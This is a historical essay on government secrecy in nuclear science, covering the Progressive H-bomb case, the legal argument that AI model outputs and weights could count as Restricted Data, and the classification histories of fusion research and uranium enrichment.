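Even the argument over which facts were public became partly secret. The published correspondence of Bethe and Kidder (2002) includes a letter that the government did not declassify until 2001. Cornell University, where Bethe worked, could not handle classified mail, so he could exchange such letters only when visiting government facilities. The magazine's lawyers and experts had trouble answering government evidence because officials opposed letting them see it. After the suit ended, the Justice Department investigated whether government scientists had leaked secrets, and newspapers reported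 that some at Argonne were under suspicion. The department closed the inquiry a year later without prosecuting anyone.

DeVolpi and colleagues sided with the magazine, but they also record facts that weaken their case. Neither Argonne nor the Department pressed them to stop, and classification officers helped two of them get the clearances they needed to assist the defence. The direct burden fell on a few people for about a year and a half, and DeVolpi and colleagues identify no line of research that anyone abandoned.

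The four were more worried that the threat of an injunction discourages physicists from publishing. Physicists who study a test ban or the spread of weapons need to derive some principles of bomb design and have colleagues check the work. The four also argued that suppressing a deducible fact keeps the public ignorant but barely hinders foreign experts, who can deduce it too. This argument is convincing where the deduction is easy, but less so where an expert might miss a step for a year, as the French physicists did.

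### The constitutional argument

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and the press, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, orders that forbid publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices wrote that the government had to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

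The government said that *The Progressive* differed from the Pentagon Papers case because the Atomic Energy Act specifically authorised injunctions, whereas no such statute had covered the Pentagon Papers. It also argued that those papers were history, while Morland's article could be of immediate military use. Warren agreed on both points. He compared the article to a wartime report of troop movements, which the Supreme Court had long said a government could stop. The government defended the born-secret reading as a way to keep sensitive ideas from spreading before officials could assess them. On appeal it went further and argued that the First Amendment does not protect technical information at all, a claim that would have exposed much of science to censorship.

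The magazine's lawyers replied that Congress cannot authorise what the Constitution forbids. They argued that any damage was neither certain nor immediate, because another country would first have to decide to build a hydrogen bomb and then succeed. They also called the Act too vague, since it covered "all data" about weapon design and left officials to decide afterwards what that meant, so a writer could not know whether his own idea was a secret. They did not dispute that the government could bring criminal charges after publication.

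The magazine had the better argument under the 1971 standard. Warren found that publication would do direct, immediate and irreparable damage by speeding up other countries' work on hydrogen bombs, but his more specific findings were only that the article "could" help a country move faster. Newspapers that supported the appeal pointed out that he had misquoted the test by requiring a "likelihood" of damage when the justices had required certainty. His worry about irreversible mistakes is harder to answer, because a prosecution after publication does not make a design secret again.

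*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal obstacles to restricting AI, reports that the born-secret reading has gone nearly unchallenged since. No other court has to follow Warren's ruling, and Congress has left the Act's wording in place. Mark and Scher think a law classifying AI research would lead to the same kind of prior restraint, but one the government would find harder to defend. The government could point to the destruction nuclear weapons had caused, but it has no comparable evidence for AI, and no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on a speculative risk.

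### AI outputs and weights as Restricted Data

Some AI systems may already fall under the Act. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, apply the born-secret reading to language models, which can combine scattered public facts much as Morland did. They argue that if a model produces instructions for building a nuclear bomb, that output may well be Restricted Data, even if the model was trained only on public documents.

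They extend the argument to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. If a developer publishes weights from which anyone can retrieve nuclear secrets, the weights, or perhaps only the ones that encode the secrets, may have been Restricted Data since training. If the developer keeps the weights private and can filter the model's outputs, perhaps only the outputs are Restricted Data.

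To break the law, a developer would also have to intend to injure the United States or have "reason to believe" that the information would be used to do so. Zhang and Henderson observe that Warren seemed to assume this requirement was met once he had decided that the information was harmful. A court that followed him might treat a developer's public warnings about nuclear risk as evidence against the developer. The Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could demand to examine a model's outputs, and the Attorney General could ask a court to block the model's release.

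A university that wanted to publish a model's weights would therefore have to find out whether users could extract nuclear secrets from them, including users who removed the safeguards. Researchers without clearances could not tell a real secret from a plausible mistake, and an official who told them which answers were correct would be confirming secrets, as in 1979, so the university would need cleared staff or a government evaluation. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and set up a process for evaluations, because smaller developers lack the informal contacts with officials that large companies have.

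If an evaluation did find Restricted Data, the university would probably have to move the weights to a secure system that most of its own students could not use. The fundamental research exemption would not help, because it does not override statutes. The university also could not remove the restricted information the way the Pennsylvania physicists cut a passage, because researchers do not understand the internal workings of these models well enough to remove one body of knowledge reliably. The university could offer filtered access through its own servers, but then outside researchers could not inspect or modify the weights.

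All of this depends on untested law. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, because they are instructions to a machine and express nothing to a person. That reading would make weights easier to restrict, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that publishing them "communicates" a bomb design. A court would also have to decide whether the developer or the user communicates a secret when the user's question draws it out, and whether a partly wrong answer counts. Export law raises similar problems. According to an analysis in Just Security, current models can probably generate technical information that needs an export licence, under rules that officials wrote for discrete transfers.

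Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets. They suggest that governments might do better to intervene at later stages. Morland and his editors had similarly agreed in 1979 that arms control would have to depend on controlling nuclear materials.

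## Fusion research in two branches, one opened in 1958 and one kept secret until the 1990s

The hydrogen bomb that Morland wrote about gets much of its power from fusion, in which light atomic nuclei join to form heavier ones. Since the early 1950s physicists have also tried to generate electricity from fusion. The usual fuels are deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their positively charged nuclei repel each other, so they join only when they collide very fast, which takes temperatures of around a hundred million degrees. At that heat the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei, and no solid container can hold it.

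Physicists have tried two main ways around this. In magnetic fusion, a strong magnetic field, usually bent into a ring, keeps a thin plasma away from the walls while it burns. In laser fusion, lasers compress a tiny pellet of fuel until it is far denser than a liquid, and the fuel burns in the instant before it flies apart.

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission funded both branches of fusion research and decided what to classify. It opened one branch in 1958 and kept the other secret. The branches also differed in ways other than secrecy.

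### Magnetic fusion in secret, 1951 to 1958

On 25 March 1951 President Juan Perón of Argentina announced that Ronald Richter, a German physicist working in a secret island laboratory, had achieved controlled fusion. The claim was false, but it led the American astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer to invent the stellarator, a twisted magnetic ring, and by July Princeton University had a government contract to develop it. In Moscow, Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm had already worked out a design for a magnetic reactor, and Perón's announcement led Soviet officials to approve it sooner. *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001) gives an insider's account of the Soviet programme.

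Early fusion research was secret because neutrons from a fusion reactor can turn other materials into fuel for bombs. Sakharov calculated that his reactor might make up to 100 grams of tritium a day, and according to Shafranov and colleagues, this prospect was decisive for the Soviet government.

Soviet physicists used code words even in top secret reports, calling plasma "goo" and temperature "altitude". The institute dismissed one prominent theorist because he knew someone who had emigrated. Vitaly Shafranov joined the programme as a theorist in 1952 but could not read most of Sakharov's and Tamm's founding reports until 1958. The American programme, Project Sherwood, was nearly as closed. As late as 1955 the government had declassified only its interest in a fusion reactor and the sites where people worked on it, according to the Department of Energy's *Drawing Back the Curtain of Secrecy*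 (1999).

British, American and Soviet physicists spent much of this period on the same idea, the pinch, in which a large electric current through the plasma creates a magnetic field that squeezes it. All of them found that the squeezed plasma was unstable. They might have saved some of this effort if they had been able to talk to one another. But each country also invented its own kind of magnetic ring, and with more contact the physicists might have settled on a single design too early.

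Igor Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet nuclear programme, began to loosen the secrecy rules on fusion research in 1955 with a conference that was still secret but had a much wider audience. Many of the attendees had never heard of the research. One of them, Boris Kadomtsev, left weapons research to work on fusion and became one of the field's best theorists.

In April 1956 Kurchatov accompanied the Soviet leaders Khrushchev and Bulganin to Britain and lectured at Harwell, the centre of British nuclear research. He described Soviet pinch experiments to about 300 physicists, with equations and high-speed photographs. According to *60 years ago*, a history by ITER, the international fusion project in France, the lecture contained no revelations because the British and Americans had been doing very similar work. The lecture's effect was political. A week later, a member of the British parliament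 asked whether Britain could now publish equivalent information (Hansard, 1956). Some American officials suspected a trick to make naive physicists give away secrets.

In September 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission voted three to one to seek British agreement to declassify the basic science of magnetic fusion. According to the minutes (*Meeting No. 1228*, 1956), Commissioner Harold Vance said the purpose was to bring in more scientists, which would raise the chance of a major discovery or shorten the time to a working reactor. The commissioners planned to keep the critical reactor technology secret.

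The chairman, Lewis Strauss, voted against. He and another commissioner, Willard Libby, disagreed about the effects of the Smyth Report's disclosure of the basic theory of gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium. Libby believed the release had improved the American process, while Strauss thought the Russians had probably developed theirs from it. They could both have been right, but releasing magnetic fusion research was much easier to justify because nobody had a working process to copy.

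While the governments negotiated, physicists learned about one another indirectly. At conferences in Stockholm in 1956 and Venice in 1957, people from the secret programmes gave talks that did not mention fusion reactors, but they recognised their counterparts from the contents. In January 1958 British newspapers reported that a Harwell machine called ZETA had heated a plasma to about 3.5 million degrees, a result that was wrong. Shafranov and a colleague tried to work out from the newspapers how ZETA was built, but guessed wrong.

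The United States and Britain declassified the rest of their magnetic fusion programmes on 30 August 1958, just before a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. In a joint statement, they said that they expected the release to help the research but that useful power might still take many years, as reported in *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies* (1958), an article in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*. The Soviet Union published four volumes of its own reports. Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet experiments, called the conference "a fair of ideas".

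Openness almost did the field some harm at first. Spitzer's stellarator attracted the most attention at the conference, and it impressed Kurchatov so much that he pressed his own group to build one instead of T-3, the new ring-shaped machine it was working on. T-3 was a tokamak, the type descended from Sakharov and Tamm's design. Unlike a stellarator, a tokamak gets part of its magnetic field from a current through the plasma itself. Shafranov and a colleague had to write a defence of the tokamak, and the group kept building T-3.

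### The British check of the Soviet tokamak

For most of the next decade the main worry was that plasma leaked out of magnetic fields much faster than simple theory predicted. Physicists called this leakage Bohm diffusion, and if it occurred in every machine, a practical reactor would be almost impossible. They could now debate the problem openly at conferences every few years. In 1961 the Soviet experimenter Mikhail Ioffe reported a way to stabilise plasma in a straight machine, and Kadomtsev explained why it worked. At the 1965 conference Artsimovich said that his tokamaks held their plasma almost ten times longer than the Bohm limit. Spitzer, who summed up the experiments there, did not think this settled the question.

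In August 1968, at a conference in Novosibirsk, Artsimovich announced that electrons in T-3 had reached more than 10 million degrees and that the plasma had lasted 10 to 20 milliseconds. ITER's *August 1968* compares this with Princeton's stellarator, which had never passed one million degrees or one millisecond. Many in the audience did not believe him. Melvin Gottlieb, the director of the Princeton laboratory, told him he must have measured "runaway" electrons, a small group moving much faster than the rest, which would make the plasma look hotter than it was.

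Artsimovich invited the British to measure the temperature themselves. Physicists at Culham, the British fusion laboratory, had spent several years developing a method called Thomson scattering. They fired a laser pulse through a plasma and collected the faint light that its electrons scattered. Moving electrons change the colour of the light, so a hotter plasma scatters a wider spread of colours. A few runaway electrons hardly affect the spread, so the physicists could use the method to answer Gottlieb's objection.

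A team of five took about five tonnes of equipment to Moscow in the spring of 1969. ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* describes how they had to open up the T-3 tokamak to fit windows, and keep a laser aligned through a complicated set of lenses and mirrors. The tokamak's generators shook the basement floor where they put the laser. They got their first clear measurement on 22 July, and by early August they had aimed the laser at 88 plasma shots. They published their results in *Nature* that November as *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969). The temperatures ranged from 100 to 1,000 electronvolts (about 1 million to 12 million degrees) and agreed with other methods wherever a direct comparison was possible.

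Princeton immediately decided to convert its stellarator into a tokamak, and within about six months the new machine had matched T-3. Laboratories in France, Germany and Japan also turned to tokamaks, and some American and European laboratories ended other lines of research.

The check would have been nearly impossible while the research was secret. The Kurchatov Institute was also a weapons laboratory, and even in 1969 the British team needed top-level clearance for the trip, according to *Mission to Moscow*, an account by the UK Atomic Energy Authority. But publication alone had not persuaded most Western physicists. They had been able to read about Soviet ring machines since 1958 and had heard encouraging results in 1965, yet most changed course only after a team they trusted had used its own instruments on the machine. Without the visit, Princeton might have kept working on stellarators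 for several more years, or someone might have built a small tokamak to check the Soviet results. The Soviet side was not fully open either. American physicists helped Ioffe win a Ford prize, but Soviet officials made him refuse it.

### Laser fusion and the rules of 1970

Laser fusion began in a weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, where the bomb designer John Nuckolls calculated in 1960 that a tiny amount of fuel could ignite without an atomic bomb to set it off. The first laser appeared that summer, and by 1961 he and his colleagues thought a giant one might ignite the fuel. Nuckolls (2007), in *Contributions to the Genesis and Progress of ICF*, recalls that other bomb designers regarded his secret memos as science fiction and called them "Nuckolls' Nickel Novels". Livermore started a small laser fusion programme in 1962, mainly for its possible use in weapons research.

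The Commission's first classification rules for the field, issued in 1964, made everything secret. Officials feared that lasers might one day set off a new kind of weapon, and laser fusion also used the same physics and computer codes as bomb design, according to the National Research Council's *Assessment of Inertial Confinement Fusion Targets* (2013).

By the late 1960s physicists in France, Italy and the Soviet Union were openly heating fusion fuel with lasers, so the Atomic Energy Commission had to say which parts of the subject were secret. Its 1969 rules left simple heating open but classified most work on compression. The July 1970 version, *Lasers and Their Applications* (1970), also classified theoretical calculations of how laser light might compress a material. It stated that holding a plasma with electromagnetic fields alone was unclassified. A professor could therefore publish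 a calculation about plasma in a magnetic ring, but one about plasma compressed by a laser was secret from the start.

The Commission issued four versions of these rules between April 1969 and the end of 1970. It made only 125 numbered copies of the July version, so few researchers outside the government could have known exactly where the boundary was.

In February 1971 a panel under the physicist Frederick Seitz suggested loosening the rules. The Pentagon and the weapons laboratories warned that this would be dangerous. But Livermore's director, Michael May, wondered whether releasing much of the technology might serve the country better than secrecy, because he expected release to stimulate at least as much work at home as abroad. McCool (1971) circulated May's letter to the commissioners with other papers in *Laser Classification Panel*.

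The same papers contain a little evidence of harm. Moshe Lubin, who led laser fusion research at the University of Rochester, told officials that the rules curtailed his work "to some extent", but he did not object strongly. An energy company decided not to put its own money into the field, for reasons the papers do not give. The Commission's director of classification thought that the policy had not yet caused "any unmanageable problems", but he expected serious political trouble if it continued for long. These are an official's impressions, and he could not count the researchers who had avoided the subject altogether.

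### KMS Fusion and the release of 1972

Most of the political trouble came from one company, KMS Industries in Michigan. Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, had consulted at Los Alamos and knew how hydrogen bombs worked. After the Commission sent him to a fusion conference in Novosibirsk in 1968, he ran computer simulations of a laser striking a ball of fuel. He expected the laser to heat the fuel, but in the simulations it also crushed the fuel. He took the idea to Keeve Siegel, a physicist turned businessman who ran KMS, and in 1969 they told the government about it.

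Officials ordered them to stop. They suspected Brueckner of making commercial use of knowledge from secret work and threatened him with jail, according to Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015). Brueckner insisted that he had known nothing of Nuckolls's calculations. *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008) records that he later accepted that his knowledge of the hydrogen bomb had probably influenced his thinking. The born-secret rules were difficult to apply because neither Brueckner nor the officials could cleanly separate what he had remembered from what he had worked out.

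The Commission eventually let the company continue under a contract that gave it no money but bound it to the secrecy rules. Its research subsidiary, KMS Fusion, employed about 40 scientists. Brueckner's papers suggest that they had to be American citizens who had never worked on military lasers, which would have excluded many of the leading laser experts. One patent he applied for in July 1970 was not granted until October 1981.

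In May 1972 the Commission allowed Nuckolls to present some of his work at a conference in Montreal, and in September he and his colleagues published it in *Nature*. Scienceline treats the release as the government's response to Siegel, who had been telling newspapers that officials were silencing him. Nuckolls says he had been asking for the release since 1970 and had persuaded the Commission's classification committee himself. Siegel's public complaints and Nuckolls's requests probably both contributed to the decision.

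The release badly hurt KMS Fusion, because anyone could now pursue the idea it had hoped to own. It also upset Brueckner, who saw a rival publish things that secrecy had kept out of his own papers. Nuckolls worked for a government laboratory and could argue his case to the people who made the rules, which was much harder for a private company to do. The agency that controlled what KMS could publish also funded its main competitor.

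Still, secrecy did not ruin KMS. Brueckner told Wellerstein that the Commission had been strict but fair and had delayed him by only a few months, although Wellerstein notes that the letters from the time are angrier. In 1974 KMS announced that its lasers had produced fusion, but its pellets were not igniting as calculated. Brueckner and his colleagues had thought that about one kilojoule of laser energy might be enough, and were wrong by a factor of about a thousand. Brueckner left that year. Siegel had a fatal stroke in 1975 while asking Congress for money, and the company gave up fusion research after losing its government funding in 1990, according to LastTechAge's *KMS Fusion* (2015).

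Better access to secret work would probably not have prevented KMS's mistake. Nuckolls reports that Livermore, which had full access to the secret work, made rough estimates in the early 1970s that agreed with Brueckner's. Livermore's more careful calculations did show that a power plant would need a megajoule or more. But Livermore was also surprised in the late 1970s, when its large new laser, Shiva, produced many fast electrons that heated the fuel too early and made it hard to compress.

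### Indirect drive and the decision of 1993

The 1972 release covered direct drive, in which the lasers strike the pellet itself. By August 1974 officials had declassified nearly all work on it, but they kept indirect drive secret. In indirect drive, the lasers heat the inside of a small metal cavity, and X-rays from its walls compress the pellet more evenly. The physics of indirect drive is closer to that of a hydrogen bomb.

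Partial openness changed how Livermore worked. Nuckolls recruited young physicists from leading graduate schools, and they published most of their results, which was unusual in a weapons laboratory. He also had to defend the work to sceptical university audiences, including Hans Bethe at Cornell and Richard Feynman at the California Institute of Technology. But these discussions did not cover the laboratory's most promising approach.

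In 1976 Livermore produced fusion with indirect drive for the first time. Shortly afterwards a Soviet physicist, Leonid Rudakov, visited and described his own idea for an indirect-drive pellet. His hosts could not tell him that they had been calculating such pellets since 1960 and had just made one work. Rudakov's visit shows that the main rival already had the basic idea, and that secrecy was mainly keeping the Americans from discussing it with him.

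After 1974, officials declassified little more until the late 1980s. In 1990 the Energy Secretary ordered a review to remove unnecessary restrictions on research that might lead to power plants, and in March 1991 the reviewers recommended declassifying almost all information about small laboratory pellets. Officials declassified indirect drive that year. On 7 December 1993 the Department of Energy declassified nearly all the remaining information on laboratory experiments, as part of an "openness initiative" by the new Energy Secretary, Hazel O'Leary.

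The department explained that researchers abroad were publishing their own work, which in many cases duplicated earlier American results that were still secret. Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reported that scientists in Japan, Germany and elsewhere were "finally" getting a detailed look at experiments on Nova, Livermore's largest laser. The Americans had lost credit for the work that foreign groups repeated, as they had with the reactor measurements of the early 1950s. Nobody seems to have counted the duplicated results or estimated what they cost.

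### The National Ignition Facility and the remaining secrets

In 2013 the National Research Council listed three things that were still secret: parts of some computer codes, certain pellet designs, and the details of some past experiments. The most important of these experiments were Halite and Centurion, two series of underground nuclear tests in the 1970s and 1980s that explored how much energy a pellet needs to ignite. The Department of Energy has since released a little more. *Declassification Determination* (Moury) declassified most results from LASNEX, Livermore's main code for designing pellets, as long as the pellet itself is unclassified, but it did not declassify the code.

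Outside designers can therefore see what LASNEX predicts for an open design, but they may not be able to examine how the code produced the prediction. The Council warned that this could be a serious problem for a commercial power plant. Even if the fuel pellet were unclassified, the company might need classified computer codes, and staff with clearances, to make the pellet or judge its quality.

The underground tests strongly influenced the National Ignition Facility, a laser the size of a football field that Livermore built to ignite a pellet by indirect drive. Nuckolls wrote that the results had "greatly increased confidence" in laser fusion, and that the government would obviously not be building such a machine if the results had been unfavorable. Scientists without clearances had to take his word for it. He expected attempts at ignition to begin in 2010, but the facility first achieved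 ignition in December 2022. More outside scrutiny of the evidence might have produced a more cautious forecast, though optimistic forecasts are common throughout the history of fusion, including in the open branch.

In the 2022 experiment, the fuel released more energy than the lasers delivered to the target. The facility has since repeated ignition and reached higher yields. It is still a long way from being a power station, because its lasers draw far more electrical energy than the fusion releases and a power station would have to fire many shots a minute. Nagle explains in *How Cold War secrecy helped fuel the latest fusion energy breakthrough* that the facility's main purpose is to help maintain American nuclear weapons without explosive tests.

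### Difficulty and weapons money

Comparing the two branches does not show that the open branch did better. Magnetic fusion advanced quickly after the tokamak check. Physicists often measure progress by multiplying the plasma's density, its temperature and the time it keeps its heat. By this measure, the European tokamak JET did about 30,000 times better in 1991 than T-3 had done in 1969, based on figures in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2021). But laser fusion, which stayed secret for much longer, was the first to get more energy out of its fuel than it put in, and no magnetic machine had done so by 2022.

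The branches also posed different technical problems. A small group could build a useful tokamak with the magnets and power supplies of the 1960s. Laser fusion needed lasers about a thousand times more energetic than the early optimists had hoped, and declassifying indirect drive in 1976 would not have produced such lasers. Much of the delay between the first calculations in 1960 and ignition in 2022 was therefore probably unrelated to secrecy.

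Funding further complicates the comparison, because laser fusion's connection to weapons brought it both secrecy and money. In the 1970s Livermore's laser fusion budget grew to more than $100 million a year, nearly all of it from the weapons programme. The government paid because bomb designers could learn things from the experiments that they could otherwise learn only from nuclear tests. If laser fusion had looked as harmless as magnetic fusion, it would probably have been open much earlier, but it might never have had a laser large enough to achieve ignition.

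A fairer comparison is between direct and indirect drive from 1974 to the early 1990s. Both belonged to the same field, used similar lasers and drew on the same budget, but direct drive was open, while indirect drive was mostly secret. During this period the University of Rochester became a leading centre for direct drive, while indirect drive in the United States stayed largely within the weapons laboratories. Indirect drive was the approach that eventually worked, so the secrecy rules seem to have kept most academic physicists away from the more successful line of research. Some of them might have preferred direct drive anyway, and Livermore had sound technical reasons for choosing indirect drive. The clearest losses are the duplicated work abroad and the nearly two decades in which few outsiders could criticise Livermore's main approach.

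Secrecy may have provided some security. It could not have hidden the idea of indirect drive from the Soviet Union after Rudakov's visit, but it might have slowed countries that had no hydrogen bomb. In 2013 the National Research Council still thought that indirect drive was more likely than direct drive to spread weapons knowledge. It also pointed out that knowing the physics is different from knowing how to design a weapon, and that no fusion laboratory can replace the experience a country gains from nuclear tests.

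## Isotope separation from the calutron to laser enrichment

A country that understands the physics of a bomb still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and enriching uranium means separating its isotopes. Isotopes are atoms of one element with different numbers of neutrons, so they differ slightly in mass but behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Scientists first wanted to separate them as tracers for biology and industry, according to Waters (2003) in *The American Gas Centrifuge*. Physicists also need nearly pure samples to measure how a single isotope behaves. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons need about 90 per cent.

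Chemistry is little help in separating isotopes, so physicists exploit small differences in their mass or in the light they absorb. A calutron sends electrically charged atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter ones more. In gaseous diffusion, a uranium gas seeps through porous barriers, and the lighter molecules get through slightly faster. A gas centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules crowd towards the wall. Laser separation uses light of a precise colour to excite one isotope but not the other, so that the two can be separated. By the 1950s the United States relied on gaseous diffusion, which worked well but used enormous amounts of electricity.

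### The Dutch calutron of 1953

Jacob Kistemaker, a young Dutch physicist, borrowed the Smyth Report for 24 hours in October 1945 and read it through the night. The next year he went to Copenhagen to work with Jørgen Koch, who had built a small magnetic separator. They wrote to Ernest Lawrence, the American inventor of the calutron, to ask about ion sources, the part that produces the charged atoms. Lawrence replied that the calutron was one of the most secret parts of the bomb project.

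Kistemaker started building his own separator in Amsterdam in January 1947. The principle was simple, but the high-voltage ion source kept sparking, and he solved the problem only in early 1953, using specially shaped metal caps. That February the United States declassified much of its calutron technology but kept its own version of the caps secret. In March Kistemaker saw similar caps at Harwell, on an old British test machine that American rules did not cover because the British had developed it themselves. An American visitor to Amsterdam inadvertently confirmed the secret when he saw the Dutch caps and said, "Ah, you found it."

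The Dutch calutron enriched its first uranium that summer. The sample contained less than a milligram of uranium-235. A second, larger sample went to the Norwegian-Dutch reactor for Popovic's measurement.

Kistemaker later claimed that progress in Amsterdam had forced the Americans to reveal their calutron data. This is unlikely because the main release came months before he had enriched any uranium. John Cockcroft, who directed Harwell, said that milligram quantities were "of no interest to us".

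Secrecy probably delayed the Dutch. They spent six years on a machine that the Americans had already built, and much of the trouble came from the ion source, a problem the Americans had solved. But Kistemaker's laboratory was also small, the country was recovering from occupation, and he had difficulty making the magnets.

The 1953 release may also have done harm. Iraq chose the calutron for its weapons programme in the 1980s, when much of the American technology had been public for about thirty years. In 1961 a chemist at Oak Ridge had dismissed the calutron as too inefficient to worry about as a route to the bomb.

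### The centrifuge in America, 1934 to 1960

Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia, first separated isotopes with a centrifuge in 1934. He used chlorine, and the work was ordinary open research. After the discovery of fission he turned to uranium, and the centrifuge became an early favourite of the wartime bomb project. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012), a summary of research by R. Scott Kemp of Princeton University, reports that the centrifuge received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion in 1941. But the machines tended to break down, and the project abandoned them in January 1944.

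Kemp thinks the centrifuge could have worked during the war. The improvements that later made it reliable used engineering older than the bomb project, and Wellerstein calls them "clever, but hardly revolutionary". Because the project had concentrated its centrifuge research under Beams, no rival American group was likely to find the improvements he missed.

After the war Beams continued the research on a small scale until 1951, when the Atomic Energy Commission advised ending it. Waters, an engineer who worked for an American enrichment company, describes the Virginia work as lasting into the late 1950s, so it may have shrunk and revived rather than stopped for good. In 1954 a committee recommended a proper development programme, but the Commission never carried it out. A Commission staff paper of April 1960 attributes the neglect to the lack of any foreseeable need for a centrifuge plant,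 estimates suggesting that centrifuges could not compete with diffusion, and budget considerations. *Control of and Cooperation in Gas Centrifuge Research and Development Technology*, a memorandum the Commission sent to the State Department that year, gives a similar explanation. Kemp (2009), in *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*, agrees that the United States did not see centrifuges as a viable alternative to the diffusion plants it already had.

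Lack of demand therefore explains the American neglect in the 1950s better than secrecy does. Secrecy may have made the neglect worse, since other American universities could not easily have taken up the Virginia research when most of it was classified.

The working centrifuge design came from a closed institute on the Black Sea, where the Soviet Union put about sixty Soviet and German-speaking scientists to work after the war. Two of the captives there, Max Steenbeck and the Austrian Gernot Zippe, developed a light, simple machine that ran reliably. The Soviet authorities let them go home in 1956.

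In April 1957 Kistemaker, who had moved on from calutrons to centrifuges, held a symposium in Amsterdam. Zippe asked to attend, but Kistemaker had never heard of him and turned him down. Zippe rode his motorcycle from Vienna anyway and found that he was far ahead of everyone else there. He talked to Kistemaker in private for two hours, and within days the Dutch had changed their design. By the time Kistemaker visited him in June, Zippe had made an agreement with a German company and could not tell him any more. Commercial secrecy had ended their exchange three years before the American government tried to classify centrifuge research.

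The wartime failure of Beams's design may have had less to do with secrecy than with how many people worked on the problem and for how long. Openness might have let more engineers spot the design's flaws, but German and Dutch researchers who worked openly in the 1950s missed the needed improvements, and a secret Soviet laboratory found them.

American intelligence had noticed Zippe, and the Commission questioned him in Washington in 1957. The next year it brought him to the University of Virginia to reproduce his Soviet work. The project was unclassified, and his progress reports are still public.

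In 1960 the Commission hired Union Carbide, which ran its diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, to find out whether centrifuges would be economic and how easily other countries could build them. Within 15 months a team of at most 15 people had mastered the machine, learned to make every component and operated a cascade, a set of connected centrifuges that enrich the gas in stages. National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) takes these figures from Kemp. The barrier was clearly low for an industrial country, but the team's speed is weak evidence of what a poor country could do, because the team had the support of an experienced nuclear contractor.

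### The agreement of 1960

Officials were already worried before Union Carbide built anything. In February 1960, a company study estimated that a highly industrialized country such as Sweden could produce weapons material with centrifuges in about five years, and that a country with little industry might do so in eight with foreign help. A small plant would need little floor space and far less electricity than a diffusion plant, so it would be easy to hide.

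The Commission believed that West Germany had the most extensive centrifuge programme in the world. German groups at the universities of Bonn and Kiel, among other places, did unclassified research, as did the Dutch. American classification would achieve little if the Germans and Dutch continued to publish, so the Commission wanted both countries to classify their work. If they refused, it was prepared to consider declassifying American research and exchanging results openly instead.

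*The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes doubts about classification inside the American government. Arthur Hartman, a State Department official, warned that classification could "hold back development" and make people suspect a secret German weapons programme. He also thought German companies might see it as an American attempt to keep a monopoly on reactor fuel. General Electric and Dow Chemical also wanted to develop centrifuges without classification. John McCone, the Commission's chairman, told Congress that controlling the secret "might be an almost entirely impossible thing", but he thought it was "worth trying".

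In July 1960 American officials visited Bonn, The Hague and London. They gave the Dutch a two-page guide to which parts of centrifuge research the United States kept secret. Kistemaker told them that the Germans had already "widely published" their research on gas flow and cascades, but not some of the practical know-how. The Americans concluded that know-how and future improvements were still worth protecting. The British, who had already classified their own research, doubted this. They thought a country might make weapons material from what was in print, though not economically.

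No country wanted to act alone. West German law did not allow the government to classify research that was open in Britain or the Netherlands. The Germans also feared publicity, and they were furious when a trade newsletter, *Nucleonics Week*, printed an accurate account of the confidential talks. They went ahead anyway and announced their decision in October. The Dutch followed in March 1961, completing what officials called a "gentleman's agreement", which the four governments never formalized in a treaty.

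The campaign to keep the centrifuge secret also drew attention to it. On 11 October 1960, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* put the centrifuge on their front pages. *Time*'s "Atoms at Retail" suggested that "Mao, Castro, Nasser or whoever" might soon have a bomb. A government that had overlooked the centrifuge could now read that American officials considered it a serious route to a bomb.

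### University research after the agreement

Wilhelm Groth, who led the centrifuge research at Bonn, visited the Commission in September 1960. He said he preferred "industrial secrecy" to state secrecy, which he thought would discourage research and investment. He also thought it was a bit late for state secrecy, though it might help marginally to stop the spread of weapons. Beams was at the meeting, but for security reasons he did not want Groth to visit his laboratory in Virginia, where Zippe had been writing unclassified reports the year before.

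Kistemaker complained that secrecy would complicate cooperation with the Germans, and that neither Dutch industry nor the foundation that paid for his research would welcome it. In 1998 he still called the secrecy "ridiculous" and said it had caused "tremendous problems". Two groups that had been free to compare results now needed their governments' permission. Kistemaker and Groth both describe this change, though neither is a neutral witness, because both had programmes to protect.

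Centrifuge research became a very small field in the United States. Through 1966, no more than about 600 Americans had held clearances for it, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion, according to a Commission report cited by Burr. Wellerstein finds it odd that the American rules at first stopped Americans without clearances from working on centrifuges, although foreigners had made the important advances abroad.

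Centrifuges improved quickly in secret. Waters reports that in less than ten years American contractors developed machines with about a hundred times the output of Zippe's 1960 model. Once the basic design worked, what remained was mostly engineering, which companies with government contracts could do at least as well as universities. The agreement therefore seems to have excluded academics from the field without obviously harming the technology. It is much harder to say whether open research would have produced better centrifuges or found other uses for them.

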